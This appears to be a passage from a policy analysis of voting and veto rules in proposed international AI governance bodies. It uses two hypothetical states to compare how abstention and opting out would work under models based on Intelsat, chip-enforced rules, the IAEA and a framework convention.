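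Under the draft, the United States and China have vetoes instead of opt-outs. Deadlock in most consensus bodies leaves no rule in place, but here the training limit already applies, so either state can stop the other from loosening it. Either can also block a tighter limit, which could matter just as much. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued for three years under a fixed limit, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that had previously needed 27 times as much computing. The draft restricts research on such algorithms partly for this reason.

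Each Council member can also block a challenge inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, because the Council must approve these inspections by consensus. Scher and colleagues model the inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its rule. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accusing state nor the accused may vote. In a council of two, excluding both states would leave nobody to vote, so the draft could adopt that clause only after the Council had expanded.

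A Council member could presumably also block a finding that it had violated the agreement. Any party with credible evidence may still act without the others' consent, by imposing sanctions or, as a last resort, sabotaging or bombing the facilities. The Council reviews the action afterwards, again by consensus. The veto may reassure both powers when they sign, but it leaves them few agreed ways to resolve suspected violations without force.

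### Votes in proportion to investment

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on Intelsat, a consortium that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. Members' votes depended on how much they used the system. The United States had 60.1% of the vote, but 14 kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support for those decisions.

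For some of these decisions, including the budget and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. European governments could therefore delay a budget but not block it permanently. A frontier AI body could use the same rule for abstentions. If several members abstained on a new test, the test would be delayed for 60 days, and a lower threshold would then apply.

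Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model to artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, which determines votes, and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have agreed to stop training frontier models. Other investors could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no vote.

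A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Forethought argues that limiting the other countries' influence to a few decisions makes the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include releasing model weights, deploying a model and choosing its alignment targets, the goals and behaviour that developers aim for in training.

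A new safety test would probably count as a deployment decision. Suppose Delvia is a founder with 2% of the votes. The nine founders together have 67%, just over two-thirds, but only 65% if Delvia abstains. The test would then fail if the rule requires two-thirds of all votes, unless other investors made up the difference, but could pass if it requires two-thirds of the votes cast. Forethought's outline allows either reading, and the General Assembly's phrase "present and voting" would specify votes cast. Delvia's abstention would not defeat the other condition, because up to three founders can withhold their agreement.

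Members must stop training frontier models outside the project. If Estmark refused, it would lose its good standing, cheap access to the project's models, and trade in AI products. It could still train whatever models it liked if it accepted these losses.

An American refusal would be harder to deal with. Forethought's list of major decisions does not mention limits on the size of training runs, so the United States could probably vote one down alone. To guard against the United States seizing the project, half the data centres would be outside the country, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights, if technically feasible, so that nobody could use them without the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The outline gives no voting rule for the kill switches. If each founder could use them alone, Delvia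 would have far more power than its 2% of the votes would give it.

Forethought expects many of its proposal's specifics to be wrong. The proposed arrangement is also temporary, with a new agreement due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's founders made a similar promise, and in the agreements that took effect in 1973 the United States accepted a 40% cap on its votes. A fixed renegotiation date gives a dissatisfied member a reason to stay that an opt-out does not.

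### Rules built into chips

In *Part III* of their study of chip safeguards, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe an agreement that the hardware would enforce. A tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip would permit only the computations that the current rules allow. To change the rules, states would have to sign a software update.

In the simplest version, each of a few named approvers, probably major states or blocs, must sign every update. One refusal can block a new restriction, so the rules can be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. Each update expires, for example after three months, so that chip owners cannot keep using old rules. If the approvers have not agreed on a new update by then, the chips lock.

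An approver could exploit that deadline to extract concessions, so Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the existing rules. But if there were three approvers, two could still withhold their signatures to put pressure on the third. If a single signature were enough to extend the rules, a state could publicly sign a stricter rule while secretly extending the old one for its own data centres. Chips that prove which rules they are running would make this harder, though a government could claim that some chips had been lost in transit.

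The alternative is to require signatures representing *k* of *n* votes, with some states holding more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to insist on enough votes to block a change, which they put at *n* − *k*, though it is actually one more than that. If an update takes 7 votes out of 10, a state needs 4 votes to block it, because with only 3 the other states could still pass it with their 7. Without a blocking share, a major state could face rules that slow down the chips its own companies use or force it to share its technology.

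In the version with approvers, Delvia would have no signature. Small states might share one, but they would then need their own rule for members that abstain. If votes decide, a missing signature has the same effect as a no. The chips could instead accept a signed abstention and require two-thirds of the remaining votes, much as the General Assembly does.

As an approver, Estmark could refuse to sign a training limit. If the limit passed by vote anyway, Estmark's chips would enforce it. But Aarne and Petrie also consider permanent baseline rules that a chip would return to when an update expired. These would allow small computations and perhaps most ordinary uses of AI, but not frontier development. Estmark could then opt out by letting its update lapse, but its chips would still block the training of a frontier model.

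This avoids the usual problem with opting out of a limit, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research. They also expect the baseline rules to be very difficult to build into early versions. The agreement would still have to deal with older chips that lack the processor.

### Bodies modelled on the atomic energy agency

In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI suggested that efforts to build superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Guterres also favoured an AI agency inspired by it. The comparison usually concerns inspections rather than voting. The IAEA's 35-member board decides most questions by a simple majority, but Forethought notes that it needs a two-thirds majority to set the budget or elect the director-general.

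In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting. The 19 were 86% of the votes cast but only 54% of the board. If the rules had required two-thirds of all members, the resolution would have needed 24 votes and would have failed because of the abstentions. In an AI body with the IAEA's rule, Delvia's abstention would not block a new test.

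Estmark would have more freedom to refuse. IAEA inspections depend on agreements that each country signs with the agency, and the broader inspection rights created in 1997 apply only to states that accept an additional protocol. Iran applied that protocol for some years without ratifying it and stopped in February 2021. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers can even choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection.

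Developer states would probably want the same privilege. An AI agency on this model could then inspect Delvia thoroughly, though there is little there to inspect, but could hardly inspect Estmark at all. The Chemical Weapons Convention would be a better source for this clause, because all its parties, including those that once held the largest stockpiles, accept the same inspections.

### A framework convention

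Another approach is to begin with a general treaty and add specific rules in protocols, each binding only the states that ratify it. Bayer's proposed organisation would grow this way. Scher and colleagues also expect governments to split their draft into several agreements, as they did for nuclear weapons.

Delvia could abstain when the conference adopted a protocol on testing and decide later whether to join. Under the UN climate convention, only the parties to a protocol vote on decisions under it. If the AI convention had the same rule, Delvia would have no vote on changes to the test until it ratified the protocol.

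Estmark could decline to ratify a protocol that limits training and keep its seat in the parent convention. The parties to the climate convention decide by consensus because they have never agreed on a general voting rule. If the parent convention also lacked a voting rule, Estmark could use its seat to block a protocol it did not intend to join, as Russia could in Geneva. Treaty law already has a suitable default, under which a conference adopts a text by two-thirds of the states present and voting unless the same majority chooses a different rule.

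A two-thirds rule would let the others adopt the protocol but would not make Estmark follow it. The shipping rule of equal treatment in port could help enforce testing, because the parties could refuse to admit untested models to their markets wherever they came from. It would do less to enforce a limit on training, because Estmark could still use a larger model at home.

### Four institutions without a voting rule

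Ho and colleagues describe four possible institutions. A commission would assess the science, a collaborative would widen access to advanced AI, and a safety project would do research. A governance organisation would set standards and perhaps check compliance. Estmark could stay out of the first three without breaking a rule that bound the others, although the safety project might struggle to get access to models from Estmark's companies.

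For the scientific commission, Ho and colleagues mention the climate panel's practice of approving key texts by consensus, which would suit a commission mainly concerned with legitimacy. For the governance organisation, they write that it is unclear which procedure would be both legitimate and effective. They compare the organisation to existing bodies that make decisions in very different ways.

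The civil aviation council needs two-thirds of all its members to adopt a standard, so if Delvia sat on the council, its abstention would have the same effect as a no vote. The International Maritime Organization needs only two-thirds of the votes cast, so an abstention there would not be counted. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, works by consensus, so Delvia could let the test be adopted without supporting it.

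Estmark could file a difference under the aviation rules, reject an amendment under the shipping rules, or block the standard at the task force. The other states would get the most useful information under the aviation rules, because Estmark would have to explain how its own rule differed from the standard.

The choice of decision rule also affects who joins. Ho and colleagues suggest that small groups of frontier states may have to deal with urgent risks first, but warn that enlisting other countries later may be harder. A small group can easily choose a rule that suits developer states, and later members would have to accept it.

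| Proposal | Delvia abstains on a new test | Estmark opts out of a limit on training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Council of two | It has no vote, and the test binds it | It must leave the treaty and give up its large chip clusters |
| Intelsat model | The test may fail if abstentions count in the total | It loses trade in AI products |
| Chips with named approvers | It has no signature to withhold | It refuses to sign if it is an approver; otherwise its chips enforce the limit |
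| Chips with a set number of votes | The same as a no | Its chips return to baseline rules, if the design includes them |
| Atomic energy model | No effect on the result | It declines the inspections that need its consent |
| Framework convention | It can decide later whether to join | It does not ratify the protocol |
| Ho and colleagues' governance organisation | Depends on the voting rule | Depends on the voting rule |

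### Would states accept majority rule?

Many people doubt that governments would let others outvote them on a strategic technology, since they rarely give up their vetoes over money and security. Supporters of voting reply that states have done so before. The United States could have built a satellite system alone in the 1960s but chose to share control, partly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. The partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, include the United States, China, Russia and India, and they use weighted votes, with about 45% for the European Union and 10% for each of the others. Governments have also accepted majority voting for decades on the board of the IAEA, which deals with a subject at least as sensitive as AI.

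These examples suggest only that a developer state will accept voting if it controls the outcome, the subject is narrow, or the rule mainly affects others. The United States began in Intelsat with a guaranteed majority, and its armed forces had their own satellites. ITER's members kept unanimity for the budget and many other questions. The largest nuclear powers can accept majority voting at the IAEA because the votes are mostly about other countries' programmes.

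A body could use that pattern openly by giving each state a veto over new kinds of test and updating existing ones by majority, as the Montreal Protocol's parties can with their cuts. Aarne and Petrie mention that a state might also give up its veto because it is unsure whether it would be the one outvoted. That might persuade Japan or France, whose companies could be ahead or behind in ten years. It would probably not persuade the United States and China, which can already guess that most limits on training would be aimed at them.
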